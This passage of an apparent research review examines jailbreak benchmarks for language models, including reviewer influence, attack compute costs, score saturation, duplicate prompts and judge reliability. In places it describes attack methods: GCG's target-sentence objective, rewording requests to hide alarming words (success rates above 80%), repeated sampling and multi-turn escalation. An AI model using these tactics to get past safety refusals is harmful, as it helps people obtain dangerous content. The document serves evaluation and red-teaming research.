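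Some attack papers have clearly done without the legacy sets altogether, which is better evidence on whether reviewers ask for them. Of the 36 well-known studies whose prompts Huang and colleagues listed, 12 used none of the four, and at least some of these probably passed peer review. But they date from 2023 and 2024, before reviewers had had much time to get used to AdvBench. The same count for papers from 2026 would be much more informative.

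### Asking for an extra set, or insisting on an old one

Asking researchers to add AdvBench results is very different from asking them to replace their own prompts with AdvBench, although both requests would put AdvBench in the paper.

If reviewers only made the milder request, almost every paper would include AdvBench, but also newer tests. Readers could use the extra table to compare a paper with older work, or ignore it if they didn't trust it.

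A reviewer who insists on AdvBench as the main test does more harm, because the newer test is then reduced to a footnote or dropped. A reviewer who only mentions an old set can have a similar effect by accident. A team with two weeks and a limited budget may drop a planned experiment on a newer set to run the old one, even though the reviewer would have been happy with either.

The evidence from peer review fits the milder request better. Kargaran and colleagues found complaints about too few datasets, and D'Arcy and colleagues found requests to try another one, both of which call for adding tests. Neither group reported a category for reviewers who wanted authors to replace a new dataset with an old one, so such demands may exist without showing up in the labels.

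Some papers, such as *For Research Purpose Only*, use AdvBench for all their main comparisons. It would be useful to know whether reviewers would have scored them any lower if they had used a newer set for those comparisons, with AdvBench as a second check or left out.

### How to find out

None of these studies isolates the effect of reviewers on the choice of prompt set. A study could do so, and the easiest first step needs no experiment. OpenReview displays only the latest version of each review, but Kargaran and colleagues point out that earlier versions of the papers remain public. Someone could compare the first and last versions of every jailbreak paper submitted to ICLR and note which prompt sets the authors added. The reviews would show whether a reviewer had named the set, asked for more data in general terms, or not raised the matter.

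Doing this by hand would be slow but manageable. D'Arcy and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to process each review fully, so 200 papers with four reviews each would take around 400 hours, or less if the readers only looked for prompt sets. GPT-4 did badly at matching comments to revisions in their tests, but current models would probably do much better.

Such a count would miss authors who included AdvBench from the start because they expected a reviewer to want it. It would also miss people who avoid ICLR. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 28% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers and their reviews.

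To measure what reviewers do when AdvBench is missing, researchers would need to vary the prompt sets while keeping everything else about a paper the same. They could recruit teams with a finished attack or defence, have each team run it on AdvBench and on two newer sets, and prepare four versions of the paper:

- AdvBench only
- one newer set only
- AdvBench and one newer set
- two newer sets

Each reviewer would get one version at random and write a normal review, without knowing what differed between versions. The organisers would compare the scores and record any requests for more datasets.

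Papers with AdvBench and a newer set might score higher than papers with the newer set alone only because reviewers like to see two datasets. The version with two newer sets controls for this. If reviewers also preferred AdvBench plus a newer set to two newer sets, they would be rewarding AdvBench itself. Comparing the two single-set versions would show whether reviewers preferred AdvBench as the only test. The method would have to perform about equally well on all the sets, since otherwise reviewers might be responding to better results.

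The experiment would not have to be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* points between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviews needed for each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. If that were 1.5 points and the organisers wanted to detect a difference of half a point, they would need about 144 reviews per version, or 576 in all. That is less than 1% of the reviews ICLR received for 2026. The formula treats reviews as independent, which reviews of the same paper are not, so it would be better to recruit many papers than to collect many reviews of a few.

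Conferences have allowed randomised studies of this size before. Kargaran and colleagues cite one by Thakkar and colleagues that covered 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 and tested whether feedback from a language model could improve them. Sending reviewers altered papers is more delicate than giving them feedback, so a test of prompt sets would probably have to run as a mock review, separate from real decisions. Reviewers might then be more lenient or careless than usual.

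A mock review would still not show what authors do in anticipation. For that, a conference could announce well before its deadline that reviewers may not mark a paper down for leaving out the legacy sets. Researchers would then compare the share of jailbreak submissions that use those sets, before and after, with the same share at a similar conference that had made no announcement:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{announcement}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no announcement}}$$

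Suppose the share fell from 70% to 50% at the conference with the new rule and from 70% to 65% at the other. The estimated effect of the rule would be a drop of 15 percentage points, which would suggest that some authors had been including the old sets mainly to satisfy reviewers. The true effect could be larger, because teams often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference and may keep the AdvBench table in case reviewers there want it.

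## What else keeps the old prompt sets in use?

Researchers have reasons to use AdvBench and the other legacy sets even if no reviewer asks for them. Automated attacks are expensive to run, so it is useful to have existing results for comparison. Researchers also seem to favour benchmarks with working code and well-known authors. Some attacks need extra text that the old sets supply, and good new requests are hard to write. The evidence is strongest for cost and comparison, although cost better explains why researchers use small sets than why they use old ones.

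### What one comparison costs

Anyone who wants to show that a new attack beats GCG, the attack that came with AdvBench, has to run GCG or find someone else's results. GCG is slow. By default it takes 500 steps and tries 512 versions of the prompt at each one. A single request therefore needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model over a piece of text), plus 500 backward passes to compute gradients, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). By the same paper's count, PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the request sent to another, still needs up to 60,000 forward passes per request.

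*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts default GCG at roughly two hours per request on its author's hardware. At that speed, running GCG against one model would take:

| Requests | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (a common AdvBench subset) | 12.8 million | 100 hours |
| 100 (JailbreakBench) | 25.6 million | 200 hours |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 80.1 million | 626 hours |
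| 520 (all AdvBench instructions) | 133.1 million | 1,040 hours |

Other teams have been much faster. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), GCG took 18 to 24 hours per model for 100 requests on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or about 11 to 14 minutes per request. But a paper usually needs several attacks and several models. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) reports 18 to 50 hours per model for 100 requests with AutoDAN, another automated attack. The experiments in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* took about 2,200 GPU-hours in total.

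These costs help explain why so many papers use 50 requests. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) gives several reasons for using 50 AdvBench requests, none of which involves a reviewer. The attack prompts that GCG had produced were unavailable for comparison, and regenerating them would have cost too much. The papers on PAIR and TAP, two earlier attacks, had used the same 50 requests, and the full set contains many duplicates.

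Cost matters far less for simple attacks. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 StrongREJECT requests, and score the answers, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Computing costs therefore don't explain why someone testing a hand-written jailbreak would stop at 50 AdvBench requests. Even GCG can cost less than its reputation suggests. Beyer and colleagues found that it reaches significant success rates with far fewer steps than the default.

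### Small sets, shared sets and old sets

Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets, but they also explain the advantages of small ones. Strong attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so a larger standard set would exclude poorer research groups. Small sets let people test ideas quickly and are big enough to reveal a large effect. One team needed only 50 requests to show that attacks tailored to a particular model could almost always succeed. Beyer and colleagues also cite a finding that 100 carefully chosen questions can approximate a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions.

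A large prompt set can also limit which models researchers test. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) collected 11,279 requests, drawing on seven earlier benchmarks, and tried 70 jailbreaks on 15 open models. They had to judge about 12 million responses, and the cost ruled out commercial models except in one small case study.

Limited compute is a good reason to use a small prompt set, at least when nobody needs to separate two methods with similar scores, but it doesn't justify using an old one. GCG needs as much compute for 50 AdvBench requests as for 50 new ones.

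An old set saves money only if a team can reuse other people's results on it, which requires those people to have used the same requests. Beyer and colleagues point out that a team that picks its own subset saves itself time, but the next team then has to rerun every earlier method on that subset to make a fair comparison.

According to Beyer and colleagues, even frontier labs with large private test sets report results on public ones, to allow comparison with academic work. These labs have other tests they could use, so comparability must be a reason to use public sets even when alternatives are available.

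Reusing an old prompt set can save a team from rerunning older attacks, but published success rates are only worth copying if the new paper uses the same target model, judge and settings. Developers replace their models every few months, so a team attacking a 2026 model has to rerun the older attacks on it even if it uses an old prompt set.

Ready-made attack prompts can save more work. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) used attack prompts from JailbreakBench and needed only about four hours of GPU time in total. But these prompts age too. The JailbreakBench archive covers Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, all long out of date.

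### Working code and well-known authors

Chu and colleagues studied which safety benchmarks become popular. They compared 31 benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024 with 382 other papers on the same subjects. Twelve of the benchmarks covered jailbreaks, 13 covered hallucination and six covered prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model. Two doctoral researchers independently spent up to four hours trying to run each benchmark's code, and the group kept the better result.

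Of the benchmarks, 68% eventually ran, but only 39% ran without modification. Among jailbreak benchmarks, a third ran without modification. The usual problems were mismatched library versions and file paths that did not exist. Getting an example to run took about two hours on average. In the group's survey of 42 safety researchers, 32 said they typically spend less than two hours deciding whether a repository is usable, so many people might give up on an average benchmark before getting it to work.

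The group then compared each benchmark's features with its citation density, meaning citations per day since release:

| Feature | Relationship with citation density |
|---|---|
| Code runs, compared with no accessible code | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Code runs without changes, compared with no accessible code | Higher (p = 0.005) |
| Code needs changes, compared with no accessible code | No significant difference |
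| Highest h-index among the authors | Rank correlation of 0.71 |
| Measures of code quality | No significant correlation |
| Published at a leading conference, elsewhere or not at all | No significant difference (p = 0.072) |

An author has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. A rank correlation of 0.71 means that benchmarks with a highly cited author tended to be cited more. That could be because of the author's fame or because well-known researchers make better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

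The result for working code is also weaker than it looks. The comparison group, benchmarks with no accessible code, probably contained only about seven papers. The study found no significant difference between code that ran immediately and code that needed repairs, so it doesn't show that fixing a benchmark's code makes it more popular. With only 31 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. The data stop in November 2024, and citations are only a proxy for use. The researchers also searched for papers whose main purpose was to present a benchmark, so the 31 may well not include the GCG paper, which introduced AdvBench as a secondary contribution.

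If benchmarks became standard because reviewers approved of them, those accepted by leading conferences should be much more popular than the rest, but the study found no clear sign of this (last row of the table). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, cites research showing that most influential benchmarks came out as preprints without rigorous peer review. Reviewers therefore seem to have had little influence on which benchmarks became popular, although they may help to keep them popular.

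The same review describes how hard it is for new benchmarks to displace well-cited ones, a problem that extends well beyond jailbreak research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that machine-learning research was increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, many of them from a handful of powerful institutions. Those fields had peer review too, so the finding isn't evidence against reviewers being a cause, but it does suggest that jailbreak researchers are not unusual in continuing to use old benchmarks.

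Shared software could entrench old sets further. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from Beyer's group in Munich, offers HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT as its three sources of harmful requests, so anyone who uses it gets the old sets by default. The effect has probably been limited so far, because researchers have been slow to adopt such toolboxes and often write their own code. Beyer and colleagues blame this on inflexible, unreliable and overcomplicated software, and say that academics get little credit for maintaining it.

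### Attacks that need a target answer

Some attacks cannot run on a bare list of requests. To get a model to start its reply by agreeing, GCG needs a particular sentence to aim for, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix that GCG adds to it and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ the tokens of the chosen sentence, GCG tries to minimise

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

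Every request therefore needs its own target sentence. AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a smaller 2023 set called MaliciousInstruct all supply them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival to GCG, uses the targets from all four. Beyer and colleagues list AutoDAN and several other leading attacks that also depend on supplied targets.

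Having to write targets for a new set is a small obstacle, because nearly all targets follow the same pattern and a short script could produce them. But the wording affects the results. Beyer and colleagues note that a model which naturally agrees in other words is harder to push towards "Sure, here is", and so looks more robust than it is. A team that writes new targets therefore makes its results even harder to compare with published ones.

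Other attacks don't need a target. One is to ask the same question many times, and another is a version of GCG, included in *AdversariaLLM*, that learns from a judge's verdicts.

### The trouble with writing new requests

A rough set of harmful requests is easy to make. Zou and colleagues had a model write most of AdvBench, ten requests at a time.

Building a prompt set carefully takes longer. Souly and colleagues compared the usage policies of five providers, then checked that each request was distinct, that current models refused it and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The last check made answers easier to grade and meant that publishing them would reveal little new.

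Red-teaming can also be unpleasant. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, 2025) argues that it can harm red-teamers' mental health, partly because they have to think like attackers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there has been little empirical research on this, so nobody knows how many people avoid the work for this reason.

Legal risk is also a deterrent, but it usually doesn't favour old prompt sets over new ones. Longpre, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that AI companies' terms of service make some researchers fear suspension or legal action for good-faith testing. Sending AdvBench requests to a commercial model carries that risk too.

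The law is a much bigger obstacle on a few subjects. A UK minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that people testing models for child sexual abuse imagery faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers in a bill that became law in April 2026.

These burdens might reduce the supply of new sets, but they don't explain why researchers pass over newer sets that already exist. Restrictions on access may be part of the reason. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety prompts, is open only to verified researchers. *AutoRed* (2025) requires users to accept a responsible-use policy, and *JailBound* (2026) withholds its generated prompts.

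The JailbreakBench archive has no access restrictions. Chu and colleagues found that it contains 940 responses marked as successful jailbreaks, in plain text and without a warning. Restricting access is often sensible, but it makes a new prompt set less convenient than an old one that anybody can download.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these pressures would exist without peer review. Reviewers probably strengthen two of them, the need for comparison and the limits on computing time. A missing comparison matters more if it could get a paper rejected, and a deadline makes slow attacks harder to run. In ICLR's two-week discussion period (336 hours), one GPU taking two hours per request could run GCG on 168 requests for one model, which is enough for JailbreakBench but less than a third of AdvBench. Reviewers may also trust a benchmark more if they recognise its authors, although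 nobody seems to have tested this. Reviewers have little influence on target sentences or the law.

Each explanation predicts something different about which papers use the old sets:

| Explanation | What to expect if it matters a lot |
|---|---|
| Cost of running attacks | Small subsets in papers on slow attacks, larger sets in papers on cheap ones |
| Earlier results to compare with | Old sets mostly in papers that copy published numbers or reuse published attack prompts |
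| Working code | More use of a benchmark after someone repairs its code |
| Well-known authors | More use of sets by prominent authors than of similar sets by others |
| Supplied targets | Old sets common in papers on GCG-style attacks, rarer in papers on other attacks |
| Burden of writing requests | Few new sets on the most disturbing subjects, but normal use of those that exist |
| Reviewers | More use of old sets in conference papers than in similar work that nobody reviews |

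Researchers could use software changes to test the prediction about working code. Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library changed how programs call the company's models. Chu and colleagues found that 21 of 27 benchmark repositories used the library, and six of those had version problems that could stop them from running. Researchers could check whether use of those six fell relative to the other 15, though so few cases would give only a rough answer.

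Researchers could best test the influence of reviewers by comparing conference papers with company reports and blog posts on cheap attacks that need no target sentences, because cost and technical dependence have little effect there. If 60% of the papers used AdvBench and only 30% of the unreviewed work did, reviewers would be a plausible cause of the gap. If both figures were near 60%, habit or the wish to compare results would be a more likely reason for using AdvBench.

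Academics and companies differ in other ways, so it would be better to compare reviewed and unreviewed work by the same teams. Preprints would make a poor control group, since many of their authors plan to submit them to a conference.

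## What do scores on the old prompt sets still measure?

A low attack success rate on AdvBench or another legacy set shows that a model refuses blunt harmful requests. It is much weaker evidence that the model would refuse carefully worded ones. Most recent models refuse nearly all of the plain requests, while many attacks succeed almost every time on the older open models that researchers often test. The legacy sets are now saturated at both ends, meaning that scores are so close to the floor or the ceiling that they can't separate one system from another.

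### Plain requests and the floor

Golchin and Wetter gave ten models requests from old benchmarks without using any attack. The average attack success rate was 3.86% on AdvBench, 3.54% on StrongREJECT and 10.55% on the 200 plain instructions in HarmBench. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no harmful answers to the 207 AdvBench requests in the test. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models, gave one each.

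*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The model gave no harmful answers to 20 plain HarmBench requests. That is a small sample. After *n* requests with no harmful answer, the highest true rate that is still plausible (at the usual 5% level) is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When a model scores zero, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its true score is about 14% for 20 requests, 6% for 50 and 1.4% for 207. Two models that both score zero on a 50-request subset can therefore have quite different true scores.

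One recent HarmBench result is much worse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed scores from June 2026 in HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests from Stanford University. Models passed 67% of the HarmBench items on average, compared with 92% to 94% on the other sets of harmful requests. But a response passed only if two judge models both gave it a perfect score, and the average covers every model in the suite. A quarter of the items asked for copyrighted text, and Golchin and Wetter left such items out. HarmBench is harder than the other sets, but HarmBench scores can mean very different things depending on the items, models and pass criteria used.

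Developers have noticed the saturation too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), the safety document for GPT-5.2, reported results on a test adapted from StrongREJECT. The test combined known jailbreaks with OpenAI's own examples of forbidden requests. OpenAI had removed every example that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, handled safely, because the test was "otherwise highly saturated".

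Filtering like this makes a test more sensitive, but it also changes what the score means. Suppose a set has 100 requests and every model refuses the same 90. Model A answers two of the other ten, and model B answers five. On the full set, the models' safety scores are 98% and 95%. On the filtered set they are 80% and 50%, although neither model has changed.

Three months later, OpenAI dropped the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a replacement that uses conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies and escalates over several turns. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also uses it. The most recent scores on the old prompt sets therefore come mostly from outside researchers.

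Anthropic's tests show that scores near 100% can still be useful if the test is large. In Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of single requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The failure rate fell by more than half, and the difference is well outside the reported margins of error. On a 50-request subset of AdvBench, the same difference would be less than one request. By February 2026 Anthropic had added harder tests of its safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

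### Attacks on older models and the ceiling

At the other end of the scale, some of the near-total success comes from lenient judges. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models using 50 AdvBench requests. One was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. They scored the answers in several ways, including a search for refusal phrases and a Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. The results for Vicuna were:

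| Attack | ASR, no refusal phrase found | ASR, Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 100% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 64% |
| Rewriting | 98% | 64% |
| PAIR | 96% | 34% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 100% |
| GCG | 90% | 34% |
| Fictional scenario | 78% | 32% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 40% | 44% |
| No attack | 30% | 24% |

Six of the eight attacks scored at least 90% by the refusal-phrase check, but only one did with the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they were not jailbreaks. Nobody labelled the answers from the other attacks by hand, so it isn't clear which method was more accurate for those. Vicuna answered about a quarter of the requests without any attack, which makes it a poor model for measuring how much an attack adds.

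Some attacks do well even when the judge is a classifier trained to evaluate them. *ECHO*, an attack published in October 2026, succeeded on all or nearly all HarmBench requests about cybercrime and about chemical and biological harm, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the targets and the HarmBench classifier as judge. Later attacks can't improve much on those results. In a general category of 21 requests, ECHO's success rate ranged from 19% to 52% depending on the model, so later attacks can still score higher on parts of HarmBench.

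The target model matters at least as much as the age of the requests. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* tested its own attack ten times on each of the 20 HarmBench requests that GPT-5.4 had refused, and 24% of the attempts succeeded. A better attack could still raise that rate substantially, and a better defence could lower it. Old requests can therefore still help to compare attacks, provided the target is a recent model and the judge is strict.

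### How many different requests are there?

Many AdvBench requests are close copies of one another. Golchin and Wetter converted each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measured how similar each pair was. If *u* and *v* are two embeddings, their similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Over 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-identical neighbour at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99.

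For comparison, Golchin and Wetter took random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in its matched GSM8K sample.

The comparison with mathematics is a little unfair to AdvBench. School math problems use stories about different people and objects, so two problems that need the same arithmetic can have quite different embeddings. AdvBench requests are short and follow a few stock patterns, which makes their embeddings more similar even when the requests are for different things. The figures at 0.95 and 0.99 are more convincing than the one at 0.85, because requests that similar are less likely to be for different things.

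Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which cut AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. The same step removed none of the 200 HarmBench instructions.

Duplicates give some topics extra weight. If ten requests are nearly identical, a model that refuses one will probably refuse them all and get credit ten times. Duplicates also make error bars too narrow. The 50-request subset that many papers use is less affected because it was selected to avoid duplicates, but a random sample of AdvBench can still include them.

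### Removing the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter also noticed that the requests are full of words and phrases that give the game away, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They suspected that models were reacting to this language more than to the harm. To test the idea, they had GPT-5.1 reword each request so that it implied the harmful aim without stating it, using eight hand-written examples as a guide. They then sent the new versions to the same ten models:

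| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 (fast version) | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
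| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| **Mean** | **3.86%** | **87.54%** | **10.55%** | **79.10%** |

The results were similar on StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the method. The average attack success rate rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. This test used Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

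The original scores also poorly predicted which models would do best after the rewording. GPT-4o tied for the lowest ASR on the original HarmBench requests and had the highest on the reworded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same on AdvBench. Across the ten models, the correlation between original and reworded scores works out at about 0.34 on AdvBench, −0.03 on HarmBench and 0.43 on StrongREJECT. With so few models, none of these is clearly different from zero. The correlations may be weak partly because the reworded scores are bunched near the top, which leaves few differences to predict.

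Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 revise and resubmit the requests that had failed. After two to four rounds, every model had an ASR of at least 90% on all three sets. These later figures are less reliable than those in the table, because each new attempt is another chance for the judge to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful.

### Does the rewording result hold up?

The jump in ASR supports Golchin and Wetter's interpretation only if answering the reworded requests would do as much harm as answering the originals. They tried to ensure this by telling the judge, also GPT-5.1, to compare each answer with a description of the original harm and rate it as safer if it no longer addressed that harm. An answer also had to contain details that would be useful in practice. Answers to the original requests didn't have to meet this requirement, so the difference in scoring should, if anything, have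 made the jump smaller.

However, GPT-5.1 both wrote the new requests and judged the answers. A judge working from a request's intended meaning may find the original harm in an answer that would be little use to anyone else. A better test would have been to show people both versions of each request side by side and ask whether full answers to the two would help a criminal equally.

Three human experts checked the judge on 100 responses. It agreed with their majority verdict 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, while pairs of experts agreed with each other only 82% and 77% of the time. But one verdict was far more common than the other, which makes the judge's high agreement weaker evidence of its accuracy. If the experts had found 88 of the 100 responses unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would have agreed with them 88% of the time. Golchin and Wetter said they reported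 simple agreement, rather than a statistic that corrects for chance, because of this imbalance.

Errors by the judge still can't easily explain the whole jump. If every disagreement on safety were a harmless answer that the judge had called harmful, correcting for this would take ten percentage points off the reworded averages, leaving about 78% on AdvBench and 69% on HarmBench. Subtracting 17 points, which matches the lower end of the confidence interval for agreement, would still leave about 71% and 62%.

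The cause of the jump is less certain than its size. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse largely because of alarming words. But the rewording also hides the purpose of the request, so a model might be responding sensibly to what the user appears to want. A locksmith has good reason to refuse a stranger who asks how to break into a house, and less reason if the question is worded less suspiciously. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need harmful and harmless requests that use the same vocabulary.

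*The Illusion of Intent* describes a test of this kind on linear probes, simple classifiers meant to detect malicious intent inside a language model. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most telling words. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes were now ranking most pairs the wrong way round. They also did poorly at separating harmful and harmless prompts that shared a vocabulary. These results support the idea that alarming words are an easy shortcut, but they don't show that the same shortcut affects whether models refuse.

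Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a company that sells data for training and testing AI models. Labelbox could benefit if developers lost faith in free public datasets, which is a reason to want an independent replication but not to dismiss the result. The paper includes its prompts and settings, so another team could repeat the experiment with a different model as judge.

Two of the paper's broader claims have less support. It treats blunt wording as unrealistic because even unskilled criminals would avoid it, but it doesn't compare the datasets with a sample of real harmful requests. It also suggests that developers' private tests probably rely on the same alarming words, since those tests had found the models reasonably safe. But a private test could miss the problem for other reasons, and by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting results on difficult examples based on real conversations.

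### Vague and impossible requests

Some of the old requests would be poor test items even with perfect wording and no duplicates. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) criticizes AdvBench for including vague or unanswerable instructions, such as a request for a fake news article that could cause panic. A model could respond with a silly story about an alien invasion, and two careful judges could disagree about whether it was harmful. The paper still used 50 AdvBench requests, along with 60 from StrongREJECT, which it describes as more specific and realistic.

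Impossible requests cause a different problem. If no useful answer exists, no attack can really succeed, and any success that the judge reports is a mistake. Suppose a share *u* of the requests in a set is impossible. Then

$$\text{highest genuine ASR} = 1 - u$$

If 10% of the requests are impossible, at least ten percentage points of an attack's reported ASR of 100% come from errors by the judge. When defences are tested with a strict judge, impossible requests instead lower the ASR of every model, including one with no defence.

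The copyright requests in HarmBench raise a similar issue. The judge checks whether the model reproduced the protected text, so a model that doesn't remember the text passes even if it was willing to help.

Other requests may not be harmful enough to refuse, like the JailbreakBench requests that models answered without any attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Newer private tests have the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on hateful content in one of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules permit.

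Even a clear and answerable request may have no agreed correct answer. A judge can usually tell whether a reply looks like a set of instructions, but not whether the instructions would work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoided this problem by using biology and mathematics questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse these harmless questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. This measures how much a jailbreak reduces the quality of a model's answers, which a legacy set can't do. However, a model's refusal to do mathematics may be easier or harder to break than its refusal to help with a crime.

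### What a low score supports

A low ASR on plain legacy requests is good evidence that a model will refuse a similar request asked once in similar words. This matters because some people who want to do harm are careless or impulsive and will simply ask.

A low score is weak evidence about what happens when people ask repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues got no harmful answers from Llama 2 when they put each of the 50 AdvBench requests to it in the ordinary way. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times at the default setting of Ollama, a popular program for running models, and the Qwen3 judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the 5,000 answers were incoherent or off topic, and picking the worst of 100 gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. But a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer per attempt would be enough to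 produce this result, and at that rate a test that sent each of the 50 requests once would find no harmful answers about 70% of the time.

A low score is even weaker evidence of how a model would handle skilled attackers. The attack in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* raised GPT-5.4's rate of harmful answers from zero to 24%. It worked in 75% of attempts on harassment requests but only 2% on violence, though each category had just a few requests. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of subjects in the set.

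*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the same weakness in models with extensive safety training. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts by the most effective family of attacks, yet the automated testing drew 1,315 harmful answers from it and 620 from Claude Fable 5. An answer counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was harmful. Successful attacks usually worked within a step or two. Someone with a little persistence could therefore get harmful answers from a model that refuses almost everything on AdvBench.

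### Keeping the old sets as a minimum check

The best argument for keeping the old sets is that a bad score is still informative. The fast version of Grok 4 gave harmful answers to 36% of the plain HarmBench instructions, and Qwen2.5 7B to 21.5%. Models that fail this often have a problem that shows up without a sophisticated attack. A good score rules out only this basic kind of failure, so the sets make more sense as a test that a model must pass than as a way to rank the models that pass.

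This kind of check is most useful after a model changes. Further training for an unrelated purpose can weaken a model's refusals, and people who adapt open models may not have a safety team to notice. Large developers' models can also get worse at refusing. GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on OpenAI's filtered version of StrongREJECT. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grader errors, but the rest seemed to be a real decline on some requests about illicit activity.

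To make the check more reliable, researchers could start with the 207 distinct AdvBench requests, remove the vague and impossible ones, and ask each of the rest several times. They should also include harmless requests on similar subjects, as JailbreakBench does. If a model fails on only two or three requests, researchers should read those answers before drawing any conclusion, because the request may be flawed or the judge may be wrong.

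## Have models and defences already seen the test prompts?

Some have. One research team recently trained a model on nearly all of AdvBench, and at least two open datasets contain some of the HarmBench requests. But few people have measured such overlap for the legacy sets, and most of the overlaps they found were small. Commercial developers rarely publish their models' training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a low ASR is due to earlier exposure to the test prompts.

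### What there is to memorise

If a mathematics test leaks into a model's training data, the model may learn the answers. With a leaked set of harmful prompts, it only has to learn to refuse the requests, and the same refusal works for all of them. A model that had learnt to refuse all 520 AdvBench instructions would get a perfect score on AdvBench, but the score wouldn't show whether it would refuse a new request.

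Training a model on harmful requests is legitimate, because developers need examples of what it should refuse, and public lists are a convenient source. The problem is using the same list to measure how well the model refuses harmful requests in general.

Test prompts can distort results in four ways:

| Route | What happens | Likely effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Developers train the model to refuse the test requests | Lowers it |
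| Pretraining | The model learns from web text that quotes or discusses the requests | Could lower or raise it |
| Defences | Researchers train a defence on the test requests, or on the answers that attacks aim for | Lowers it |
| Attacks | Researchers tune an attack on the requests they later score it on | Raises it |

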